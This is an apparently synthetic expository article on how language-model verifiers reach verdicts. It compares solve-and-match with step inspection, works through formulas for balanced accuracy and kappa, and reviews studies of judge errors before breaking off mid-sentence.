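# How a Language-Model Verifier's Own Solution Shapes Its Verdicts

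## What a verifier is asked to do and two ways it can reach a verdict

A language-model verifier is a large language model (LLM) that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct. Its prompt contains the problem and a candidate solution, usually a chain of reasoning and a final answer. It outputs a verdict, which is "correct" or "incorrect", or sometimes a score. Much of the literature calls such a model a judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge. The model that wrote the candidate is the generator, and it can be the same model as the verifier. In *$V_1$* (2026), for instance, a single model writes several solutions to each problem and then compares them in pairs.

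Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It read a grade-school math problem with a solution and output the probability that the solution was correct. For each test probl, they drew 100 solutions from a generator and kept the one the verifier scored highest. This raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

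That verifier produced only a number. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These were general-purpose models with no special training in verification, and they included GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also has its verifiers reason before they judge. Researchers can read the written reasoning when they want to know where a verdict came from.

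Choosing among sampled solutions is still a common use of verifiers. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the verifier scores pairs of attempts at coding, robotics and medical tasks, and the system submits the attempt that ranks highest.

Verifiers also grade benchmarks, because simple programs that compare answers are brittle. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected. It found that 38.5% were correct, and that these had usually been rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. A language model can treat "one half" and "0.5" as the same answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) therefore has Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct grade trivia, science and medical questions with a yes or a no, though it uses a rule-based checker for mathematics problems.

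The third use is in reinforcement learning, where a verifier can supply the reward that training needs for each answer the generator produces. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a model-based verifier for both the rewards and the final evaluation. Errors do more harm in training than in benchmark grading, because training pushes the generator towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

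### Grading formats

The usual vocabulary for grading comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In single grading, the verifier sees one candidate and judges it. In pairwise grading, it sees two candidates for the same problem and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which candidate comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent results in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the results conflicted.

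Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, adopted the same remedy. Each of their pairs contains one correct and one incorrect response, so the judge only has to pick the better of the two. They point out that this can make pairwise grading easier than single grading, and that scores from the two formats do not show which format is better.

Either format can include a reference answer in the prompt as the standard for grading. When there is no reference, the judge in Krumdick and colleagues' setup receives the question and the response and has to identify any mistakes. When there is one, the prompt describes the reference as always correct and instructs the judge to begin by comparing the response with it. That description can be false, and the prompt doesn't show whether the reference came from a human expert, another model or the judge itself.

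Krumdick and colleagues compare grading without a reference to a student marking an exam without the answer key, when that student may not be able to answer the questions. With a correct key, the grader only has to compare two answers. The grading prompt in *DeepStress* (2026), written for GPT-4.1, forbids the judge from attempting the problem and limits it to deciding whether the answers match. Without a reference, the verifier has to get its standard from somewhere else, and how it does so is harder to establish.

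### Counting the errors

Suppose that a verifier grades 100 candidates, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. The counts are invented.

| | Candidate is correct | Candidate is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Verifier rejects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 72 of 80, or 0.90. The 8 correct candidates it rejects are false negatives. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. The 8 wrong candidates it accepts are false positives, and the false positive rate is one minus the TNR, or 0.40.

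Plain accuracy is 84%, but a verifier that accepts everything would score 80% on the same candidates. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, removes the advantage of accepting everything. It is 0.75 for the verifier in the table and 0.5 for one that accepts everything, the same as for a coin toss.

Cohen's kappa handles the problem differently. It measures agreement between two graders, here the verifier and the true labels, and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

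kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 0.84. The verifier accepts 80% of candidates, and 80% of all candidates are correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

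Balanced accuracy and kappa are not interchangeable. The same verifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.50. Kappa also depends on the share of candidates that are correct. If 95 of the 100 candidates were correct and both rates stayed the same, kappa would drop to about 0.29. This matters when comparing easy and hard problems, because the share of correct candidates differs between them.

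All these measures require a true label, and studies define a correct solution differently. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct if its final answer equals the known answer. Krumdick and colleagues had three human annotators grade each response as a whole and told them to mark it wrong if any part was wrong.

### Step inspection and solve-and-match

One way to reach a verdict is step inspection, in which the verifier reads the candidate's reasoning and checks whether each step follows from what precedes it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, tests this skill. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives GPT-5.4-mini the benchmark's prompt, which requires a verdict on every step and counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error. *AgentV-RL* (2026) has one verifier work forwards through the solution and another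 work backwards from the conclusion to check whether the question and established facts justify it.

Step inspection lets a verifier judge a solution without finding the answer itself. This is appealing because checking is often easier than finding. Zhou and colleagues give the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but trivial to check by multiplication.

The other way, called solve-and-match, is to solve the problem and accept the candidate only if the two final answers agree. This method doesn't use the candidate's reasoning, so a verifier can apply it even when the prompt contains only a final answer.

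Practitioners have recommended the first half of this procedure for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance* reports that OpenAI's advice includes a prompt instructing the model to work out its own solution first and not to rely on the student's. Zheng and colleagues wrote a similar prompt for GPT-4 as a judge. They also tried splitting the task into two calls. GPT-4 first answered the question alone, and they then included its answer in the grading prompt as the reference.

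A verifier might solve and match even without such an instruction. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference can rely only on its own ability to solve the question, so grading a question with a single answer means solving it again, if only implicitly.

The two procedures can overlap. A verifier that recalculates every line of a candidate is in effect solving the problem by the candidate's method, and a verifier might solve the problem first and inspect the candidate's steps only when the answers differ. Still, the two procedures can give opposite verdicts, as a very small problem can show.

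### A triangle with area 3, or 0

The problem asks for the area of the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula is half the absolute value of x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂). For these points the three terms are 0, −3 and −3, which sum to −6, so the area is 3. One can confirm this without the formula, because the two sides that meet at the origin are perpendicular, with lengths √2 and 3√2, and half their product is 3.

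This question is in MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced. GPT-4 wrote the question's reference answer, which used the right formula and coordinates but turned the second term into +3. The terms then cancelled, so the reference answer was that the area is 0 and the three points lie on a line. Krumdick and colleagues corrected this and other wrong reference answers in the benchmark.

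If a verifier makes the same slip when it solves the problem, its own answer is 0. When it is given a sound candidate solution that ends in 3, solve-and-match compares 3 with 0 and rejects the solution, which is a false negative. Step inspection checks the formula, the substitution, the three products and the sum, finds no error, and accepts the same solution.

The table adds some variations. It assumes that step inspection makes no mistakes of its own.

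| Candidate solution | Verifier's own answer | Solve-and-match | Step inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain, ends in 3 | 3 | accepts | accepts |
| Sound chain, ends in 3 | 0 | rejects | accepts |
| Chain with the sign slip, ends in 0 | 0 | accepts | rejects |
| Chain that forgets to halve, ends in 6 | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| Chain that takes the largest coordinate as the area, ends in 3 | 3 | accepts | rejects |

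This assumption is optimistic, because a model that drops a minus sign while solving may drop it again while checking, and step inspection then fails on the same line. But a model inspecting steps still has the candidate's correct version of that line to work from, unlike a model that solves the problem alone.

The two procedures reach the same verdict in the first and fourth rows, so an observer can infer little about the procedure from a single verdict. The fourth row is the more misleading of the two. Solve-and-match correctly rejects 6, but only because 6 doesn't match the verifier's own answer, 0, and it would reject the right answer for the same reason. Telling the procedures apart requires cases like the second and third rows, where the verifier's own answer is wrong, or like the last, where a right answer rests on bad reasoning.

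Cases like the last row are common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) collected model-written solutions to mathematics problems and had annotators look for wrong steps. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% in the lowest of the four problem sets, but 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, which are both sets of competition problems.

The choice of true label therefore affects which verifiers score well. Suppose a solution reaches the right final answer through a bad step. If a study labels solutions by final answer alone, a verifier that detects the bad step and rejects the solution produces a false negative, while one that solves the problem itself and compares answers produces a true positive. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier on labels of this kind and noted that some solutions with flawed reasoning would count as correct.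 A high score under such labels is weak evidence that a verifier checks the steps.

### What can be measured

Any test of solve-and-match needs the verifier's own answer, which researchers usually get by giving it the problem separately, without showing it the candidate. A problem is solved for a given verifier if that answer is right and unsolved if it is wrong, so the same problem can be solved for one verifier and unsolved for another. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), two judges each had three attempts at the tasks they were to grade. On a task about intervals, the cheaper judge succeeded all three times and the more expensive frontier model succeeded once. The frontier model's mixed results also show that "solved" can be a matter of degree.

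A model may also reach a different answer when it sees a candidate answer than when it works alone. Zheng and colleagues found an elementary mathematics question that GPT-4 could solve by itself but graded wrongly because the answers it was grading misled it.

With these reservations, solve-and-match makes three testable predictions. Verdicts should follow agreement with the verifier's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. Accuracy should fall on problems the verifier fails to solve, because it compares candidates with its own wrong answer. A reference answer in the prompt should change both results, because it replaces the verifier's own answer. A correct reference should fix verdicts on problems the verifier fails to solve, and a wrong one should cause wrong verdicts on problems it can solve.

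## What solve-and-match predicts

Two probabilities fix how accurate a solve-and-match verifier will be on a given problem. Let p be the chance that the verifier's own answer is right, and q the chance that its own answer equals the final answer of a given wrong candidate. Suppose the verifier does nothing except compare answers. It then accepts a correct candidate whenever its own answer is right, so TPR = p. It accepts a wrong candidate whenever it has reached the same wrong answer, so the false positive rate is q and TNR = 1 − q. Averaging the two rates gives

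balanced accuracy = (1 + p − q) / 2

For example, if p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the verifier accepts 70% of correct candidates and rejects 90% of wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80.

The verifier's own answer cannot be right and also match a wrong candidate, so p + q is at most 1. The verifier rejects correct candidates at a rate of 1 − p and accepts wrong ones at a rate of q, which cannot exceed 1 − p. Given equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates, it should therefore make at least as many false rejections as false acceptances. Its balanced accuracy must lie between p and (1 + p)/2, so a verifier that solves a problem 80% of the time should score between 0.80 and 0.90 on it.

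### The number of possible answers

On a multiple-choice question, q depends on how many wrong options there are. Suppose there are k options, one of them right, and the verifier's errors fall evenly on the other k − 1. Then q = (1 − p)/(k − 1), and substituting this into the formula gives

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (kp − 1) / (2(k − 1))

*Competence, Not Accuracy* derives the same expression for AUC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct candidate above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

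The verifier judges answers worse than a coin flip (balanced accuracy below 0.5) exactly when it solves questions worse than blind guessing (p below 1/k). This can happen when a question has a tempting wrong option.

| Answer format | p | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 options | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 options | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
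| Open-ended | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last three rows have the same solving ability and differ only in how often two wrong answers coincide. The open-ended row assumes unlimited possible wrong answers, so q is zero and balanced accuracy is (1 + p)/2. The verifier's score of 0.60 in that row comes from rejecting every wrong candidate and 80% of the correct ones, not from skill at judging.

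### Adding shared errors

Errors need not fall evenly, even when there are countless ways to be wrong. If a problem invites people to forget a factor of two, many wrong answers will be off by that factor. Let s be the chance that a verifier whose own answer is wrong gives the candidate's wrong answer. Then q = s(1 − p), and

balanced accuracy = (1 + p − s(1 − p)) / 2

An even spread over k options is the special case s = 1/(k − 1).

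Suppose a verifier with p = 0.3 and s = 0.5 judges 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates. It accepts 30 of the correct ones. Its own answer is wrong 70% of the time and half of those errors match the candidate's, so it also accepts 35 of the wrong ones. Only 46% of the 65 candidates it accepts are correct, compared with 50% of the original 200. With the same s, a verifier with p = 0.9 accepts 90 correct candidates. It accepts only 5 wrong ones because it makes fewer errors that a candidate could share, so about 95% of the candidates it accepts are correct.

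Shared errors also change when verdicts are worse than chance. Balanced accuracy is now below 0.5 when p is below s/(1 + s), which is one third for s = 0.5 and one half for s = 1. This can happen with open-ended answers too. On a four-option question, the verifier with p = 0.3 beats blind guessing but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.475. For this reason, *Competence, Not Accuracy* treats p > 1/k as necessary but not sufficient for useful verdicts.

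A single value of s hides variation between problems, and that variation limits what repeated checking can achieve. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes a system that keeps a candidate only if the verifier accepts it several times in a row. In his example, half the candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the candidates that passed five checks would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong candidate, the figure would be 95.3%. These figures are calculated, not measured, but solve-and-match would plausibly produce such a correlation, because a verifier that makes the same mistake each time it solves a problem will accept the same wrong candidate each time.

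### Below-chance accuracy on hard reasoning problems

Zhou and colleagues observed worse-than-chance verdicts on hard natural-language reasoning problems, with balanced accuracy below 0.5. They plot this result but do not state a value. They defined a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across their 15 models, all of which also served as verifiers, and called problems hard if that share was between 0.1 and 0.3. The full set had 901 multiple-choice problems from three benchmarks: FOLIO, where the model answers yes, no or uncertain to whether a conclusion follows; ReClor, which has four-option questions about short arguments; and GPQA Diamond, which has four-option science questions at graduate level.

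Their explanation, in an appendix, is solve-and-match. If a verifier always gets a three-option problem wrong, it never accepts a correct candidate, so TPR is 0. Its wrong answer matches half of the wrong candidates, so TNR is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.25, as in the first row of the table above.

One sentence in the appendix mistakenly attributes true negatives to cases where the verifier and the generator choose the same wrong answer. The verifier accepts the candidate in those cases, which is a false acceptance. It correctly rejects the candidate when the two wrong answers differ. The mistake doesn't change the arithmetic with three options, because two wrong answers match half the time. With four options, a verifier that is always wrong has a TNR of 2/3, but the appendix's description would give 1/3.

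A FOLIO problem that Zhou and colleagues reproduce shows a rejection of this kind. The premises are that some mammals have teeth, platypuses have none, platypuses are mammals, and humans have teeth. The question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The benchmark's answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer. Qwen2.5-72B, as verifier, judged the reasoning mostly correct but concluded that the answer should be "no" and rejected the solution.

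Anyone who brings outside knowledge about platypuses to the question would also say "no", so wrong answers to this problem probably cluster there. If every wrong answer were "no", a verifier whose own solution was always "no" would reject every correct candidate and accept every wrong one, for a balanced accuracy of 0. The 0.25 in the appendix depends on errors being evenly spread, so it isn't a lower limit.

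The explanation doesn't depend on assuming that verifiers never solve the problem. The verifiers are the same 15 models that define difficulty, so their average p on hard problems is between 0.1 and 0.3. Putting 0.1 and 0.3 into the formula, and assuming evenly spread errors, gives a prediction for each answer format Zhou and colleagues used.

| Answer format | 1/k | Predicted at p = 0.1 | Predicted at p = 0.3 |
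|---|---|---|---|
| 3 options (FOLIO) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 options (ReClor, GPQA Diamond) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 10 options (general knowledge) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. The below-chance result appeared only in their reasoning set, while balanced accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 0.65. They too attribute the difference to the number of possible answers.

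The agreement is suggestive, but the explanation came after the result, and one part of the data doesn't fit it. With three options, the formula predicts that balanced accuracy rises by 0.075 for every 0.1 increase in p, so verifiers that solve more of the hard reasoning problems should also judge answers to them better. Zhou and colleagues found almost no relationship between solving and judging on these problems. The formula alone doesn't explain this, but the relationship could look flatter if stronger models' errors coincide more often or if p varies little between verifiers.

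### Averages over easy and hard problems

The formulas describe one problem at a time, but most studies report rates over a whole benchmark, which can make a verifier look better at judging answers than it is. Suppose two problems have ten candidates each, with nine correct for the easy problem and one correct for the hard problem. A verifier that accepts everything on the easy problem and rejects everything on the hard one is right about 9 of the 10 correct candidates and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90 over both problems but 0.5 within each, because its verdicts don't depend on the candidates' answers.

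*Competence, Not Accuracy* avoids the distortion by comparing correct and wrong candidates only within the same question. With Claude Sonnet judging factual questions, this lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. Zhou and colleagues reduced it by sampling four correct and four wrong solutions per problem from each generator when possible, but very hard problems often had too few correct ones.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* also provides a test of the formula on five judges, using research-level mathematics questions with five options, where blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The table compares each judge's measured AUC with the value the formula gives for that judge's own solving rate. The measured values are pooled over questions. Claude Sonnet's within-question AUC is 0.49.

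| Judge | Share solved | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MiMo-7B | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

None of the five models was a usable judge on these questions, as the formula predicts for solvers this weak. But the formula fits the individual judges' scores poorly. Qwen-7B solved slightly more questions than a guesser would and still scored far below chance as a judge, while MiMo-7B solved far fewer and scored above chance. DeepSeek-V4-flash ran out of tokens on 75% of the questions, so its solving rate is only a lower bound.

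The paper treats the formula as an upper limit on AUC for judges that solve better than chance, because random noise in a judge's scores pulls AUC towards 0.5 and shared errors lower it. In five comparisons with Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, covering mathematics, factual questions and GPQA Diamond, the measured AUC stayed under the limit four times. In the fifth, Haiku solved 54% of the GPQA Diamond questions, which puts the limit at 0.69, but the measured AUC was 0.79.

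The paper offers two possible reasons for the violation. First, each question had only one graded answer, so answers to the same question could not be compared, and differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated the score. Second, Haiku may solve more questions when it sees a candidate solution than when it works alone. According to the paper, a success rate of 0.66 while grading would remove the violation, but its own formula gives a limit of only 0.77 at that rate. Haiku would need a success rate of about 0.69.

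### The assumptions

These predictions assume that the verifier solves the problem independently of the candidate. If it reads the candidate first and shifts towards the candidate's answer, it will accept more correct candidates and more wrong ones, and p + q can exceed 1. This influence can also help, as it may have for Haiku, when a sound candidate supplies a step that the verifier would have missed. A solving rate measured without the candidate therefore only approximates p.

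Solve-and-match in its pure form also excludes step inspection and even simple checks. If a candidate gives a probability of 1.4, a verifier can reject it without knowing the right value. *Competence, Not Accuracy* mentions checks of units and boundary conditions as cases where the formula would underrate a judge. Some evidence suggests that models can do better than this assumption allows. In *Hard2Verify*, the three models that had written the benchmark's solutions also judged their own steps, and the share they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the share it had written correctly, so the higher scores mean that the models recognised some of their own mistakes. However, this comparison covers single steps in open-ended problems, so it doesn't show how a verifier judges a whole solution with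 a short final answer.

The formulas also require a single final answer to compare, so they don't apply to proofs or essays. They also assume that the verifier recognises equivalent answers. If it doesn't, TPR will be below p even though the verifier solved the problem.

A more practical difficulty is how to count problems the model never finishes. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet was right on 84% of the questions it answered, but on only 63% of all questions. The formula gives an AUC of 0.89 with the higher figure and 0.75 with the lower one, and the measured AUC was 0.74. Models tend to run out of budget on problems they can't solve, so leaving out unfinished problems makes p too high.

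### Observations that would refute it

Several results would count against solve-and-match as a full account of a verifier's verdicts:

- **The verdict goes against the verifier's own answer.** It accepts a candidate whose answer differs from its own, or rejects one that agrees. This is the most direct test, but the verifier's answer can change between attempts, so a few isolated cases prove little.
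- **The verifier accepts correct candidates on problems it never solves.** TPR should be zero there.
- **TPR and the false positive rate add up to more than 1 on the same problem.** This test doesn't require the verifier's own answer.
- **False acceptances outnumber false rejections** when there are equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates for each problem.
- **Balanced accuracy on a problem is lower than p, or higher than (1 + p)/2.**
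- **The verdict changes when only the reasoning changes.** Two candidates with the same final answer should get the same verdict, however good or bad the steps are.

Some published figures appear to violate these predictions. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses data in which eight LLM judges accepted 93% of correct and 51% of wrong solutions to problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark, rates that add up to 1.44. *SLMJury* (2026) attributes 60 to 65% of the errors of its three best judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, to accepting wrong answers. When correct and wrong candidates have the same mix of problem difficulty, solve-and-match could produce that share only if wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones by at least three to two. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of a group of medium-difficulty mathematics problems, but its balanced accuracy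 in judging solutions to them was about 0.75, slightly under the solve-and-match minimum of 0.80.

Each of these figures is an average over many problems, so none can settle whether the verdicts follow solve-and-match. If most correct candidates come from problems the judges can solve, and most wrong candidates come from problems where the judges make the same error as the generator, both acceptance rates can be high even when every verdict follows solve-and-match. Ruling this out requires acceptance rates for individual problems, or the verifier's own answer alongside each verdict.

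A correlation between solving and judging is much easier to measure, but it can't replace such data. Checking steps also requires understanding the problem, so a verifier that inspects steps would probably also do worse on problems it cannot solve.

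## What verifiers' written reasoning and agreement tests show

A verifier that explains its reasoning before judging sometimes writes down its own answer to the problem, which a reader can compare with the verdict. Zhou and colleagues had a second model search GPT-4o's explanations for mistaken solutions, and found them in a large minority of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct candidate.

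### Fifteen models that solve and judge

The study used 4,444 problems. Of these, 2,347 were mathematics problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to competition sets such as AIME. Another 1,196 were ten-option knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and the remaining 901 were the reasoning problems described earlier. The 15 models were GPT-4o and members of the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each judged solutions from all 15, which makes 225 pairings.

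Each model first attempted every problem 64 times. Its share of correct answers estimates p, its chance of solving that problem, in the formulas above. Each verifier then judged solutions without seeing a reference answer, with instructions to identify mistakes and explain its thinking before giving a verdict. The instructions did not include solving the problem, so any solution in the explanation was unprompted.

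Verifiers accepted fewer correct candidates as problems got harder. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to solve-and-match, and one of their examples comes from a probability problem that the 15 models solved in 7.5% of attempts. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and two of them have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3.

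Qwen2.5-3B wrote a candidate solution with the final answer 1/3. GPT-4o, as the verifier, agreed that there were six outcomes and that two of them were favourable. It then rejected the solution and claimed that the correct probability was 1/5, reasoning that Bob had to return one specific ball out of the six.

Step inspection can't account for this rejection, since GPT-4o had accepted both numbers in the fraction. GPT-4o's stated reason doesn't lead to 1/5 either, because one specific ball out of six would give 1/6. The explanation shows that GPT-4o preferred a different answer, but not how it reached that answer.

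### Mistaken solutions in false rejections

Zhou and colleagues chose that example to illustrate their account, so it can't show how common such cases are. To estimate that, they drew 5,000 correct candidates from each difficulty group, out of a pool of 367,920 GPT-4o verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the verifier's written explanation for each verdict included a full or partial solution of its own and, if so, whether that solution contained a mathematical or reasoning mistake. They counted an explanation as containing a solving mistake only if both were true.

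Zhou and colleagues found that 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on their hard set contained a solving mistake, and that the share was lower on easier problems. They conclude that the verifier's own faulty solutions are a large factor in false rejections.

I would expect, on the labelling rules alone, a figure that overstates solve-and-match.

The first prompt counts implicit and partial solutions, so a verifier that only inspects a step and writes that the line should read −3 counts as having produced a solution. The second prompt gives GPT-4.1-mini the right answer and tells it to mark the verifier's reasoning as wrong if that reasoning contradicts the answer or makes any false claim. A verifier that rejects a correct candidate will often contradict the right answer somewhere in its explanation, whatever led to the rejection. Neither prompt requires the verifier to have reached a different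 final answer.

The analysis also lacks a comparison group, because Zhou and colleagues report the share of explanations with solving mistakes only for rejections. GPT-4o accepted many of the sampled candidates, and its explanations for those verdicts could contain solving mistakes too. They probably contain fewer, because when GPT-4o accepts a correct candidate, its explanation usually supports the right answer. Without the share for acceptances, the strength of the link between mistakes and rejections is unknown.

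### The other 60.9%

Some of the remaining rejections may be reasonable. The study labels solutions by final answer alone, so a solution with a correct answer counts as falsely rejected even if the verifier rejected it for a real flaw in the steps. ProcessBench showed that such flaws are common in competition mathematics.

In other cases the verifier may mark a sound but unusual step as wrong. The best judges in *SLMJury* occasionally rejected correct competition solutions because of uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. A verifier can also solve the problem correctly and then fail to recognize that the candidate's answer is equivalent to its own.

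On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens (words or pieces of words) to judge a solution and 482 to write one. Its judgments therefore had little room for both a full solution of its own and an assessment of the candidate's. GPT-4o may have relied on the candidate's working in most of these cases, or it may have solved the problems itself without writing much of its solution down.

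The labels are also uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini had to find mistakes in another model's mathematics, which is itself a verification task, and Zhou and colleagues describe no human check of its labels. If it caught 80% of real solving mistakes and wrongly flagged 20% of the other explanations, the measured share of 39.1% would correspond to a true share of about 32%. If it caught only 60% and wrongly flagged 2%, the true share would be about 64%. These error rates are invented to show how far the true share could be from 39.1%.

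Models can label reasoning well when the question is simple. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a model decided whether a piece of reasoning mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 examples, its kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, almost as high as the 0.96 between the humans. GPT-4.1-mini's first question resembles that task, while its second is harder, although having the right answer helps.

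### Whether the explanation accounts for the verdict

Even perfect labels would show only what the verifier wrote. In the ball problem, GPT-4o wrote down two counts that support 1/3 and then ruled against 1/3. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) documents a similar pattern on another task, in which judges assessed claims with evidence on both sides. The judges could favour neither side, but they often picked a side. In most of those cases, the judge had listed evidence for the opposite side in the same exchange. This was less common for the two open-weight judges, which had listed such evidence in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

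The result is a reason not to treat a verifier's explanation as a record of what decided the verdict, although weighing evidence about a claim differs from checking mathematics, and a judge can list a counterargument and reasonably find it weak. An explanation that contains a wrong answer is good evidence that the verifier produced that answer, but weaker evidence that the answer caused the rejection, because the verifier may have been inclined to reject the solution first and supplied an answer to fit. An explanation without an answer doesn't rule out solve-and-match.

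Editing the explanation would be a better test of cause. A researcher could change 1/5 to 1/3 in GPT-4o's text, remove the sentence that rejects the candidate solution, and let the model continue to a verdict. If the model now accepted the solution, the written answer would matter to the verdict; otherwise, something else would have caused the rejection.

### Sorting verdicts by agreement

Researchers can also study the verdicts without using the verifier's explanation. They collect the verifier's own answers in separate runs, then sort its verdicts by whether the candidate answer is correct and whether it matches the verifier's own.

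Real verifiers may mix the two procedures. Suppose a verifier uses solve-and-match for a share m of candidates and step inspection for the rest, and that its inspection accepts a share a of correct candidates and a share b of wrong ones. It should then accept candidates at these rates:

| Candidate | Verifier's own answer | Pure solve-and-match | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | 1 | m + (1 − m)a |
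| Correct | Disagrees | 0 | (1 − m)a |
| Wrong | Agrees | 1 | m + (1 − m)b |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 0 | (1 − m)b |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives m, and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. If a verifier accepted 95% of correct candidates that agreed with its answer and 35% of those that disagreed, m would be 0.60.

But that estimate could be badly wrong. A correct candidate's answer differs from the verifier's only on problems the verifier got wrong, and the steps are probably harder to check on those problems too. A verifier that inspected steps without ever comparing answers would produce the same two figures if it accepted 95% of correct candidates on problems it solved correctly and 35% on the rest.

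Wrong candidates offer a way around this. If a verifier keeps reaching the same wrong answer to a problem, researchers can compare its verdicts on wrong candidates that give that answer with its verdicts on wrong candidates that give a different one. Difficulty can't explain a gap between the two, because the problem is the same. Candidates with a common wrong answer might have more convincing reasoning, but a second verifier that reaches a different wrong answer can control for that. Under solve-and-match, each verifier should accept the candidates that match its own answer and reject those that match the other verifier's.

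Zhou and colleagues have the data needed for this table, but they report verdicts by difficulty, generator and verifier, not by whether the candidate's answer matches the verifier's own. A short literature search found no study that reports the table, and only indirect evidence of how often verifiers accept correct candidates that disagree with their own answers.

### Agreement as a predictor of correctness

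Some of this indirect evidence comes from *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), which tested seven models with at most 8 billion parameters. In one test, the verifier answered the question itself and a program checked whether its answer matched the generator's, which is solve-and-match with the comparison done outside the model. In another, the verifier was shown the generator's answer and had to output an immediate verdict on whether it was correct, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

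The table gives each method's average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. It covers pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the generator's by more than five percentage points.

| Benchmark | Program compares answers | Verifier's immediate "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.756 | 0.518 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.782 | 0.510 |
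| TriviaQA without one | 0.789 | 0.526 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.898 | 0.603 |

The first method's results match the solve-and-match formula. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K problems, so the formula gives a balanced accuracy of 0.95 if the model never shares an error with the generator. Its measured balanced accuracy averaged 0.957 over six generators.

If the immediate judgments came from silent solve-and-match, they should have done about as well. They did far worse, and in a second GSM8K test with eight pairs their average AUC was only 0.463. These small models evidently did not solve and compare when they had to answer at once. This is weaker evidence about verifiers that reason first, because a multi-step problem is hard to solve without any working.

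### The final-answer tokens

Gorbett and Jana's main method asks the verifier for no verdict at all. The verifier reads the problem and the candidate solution, and the researchers record how probable it finds each token, given everything before it. They combine these probabilities into a perplexity:

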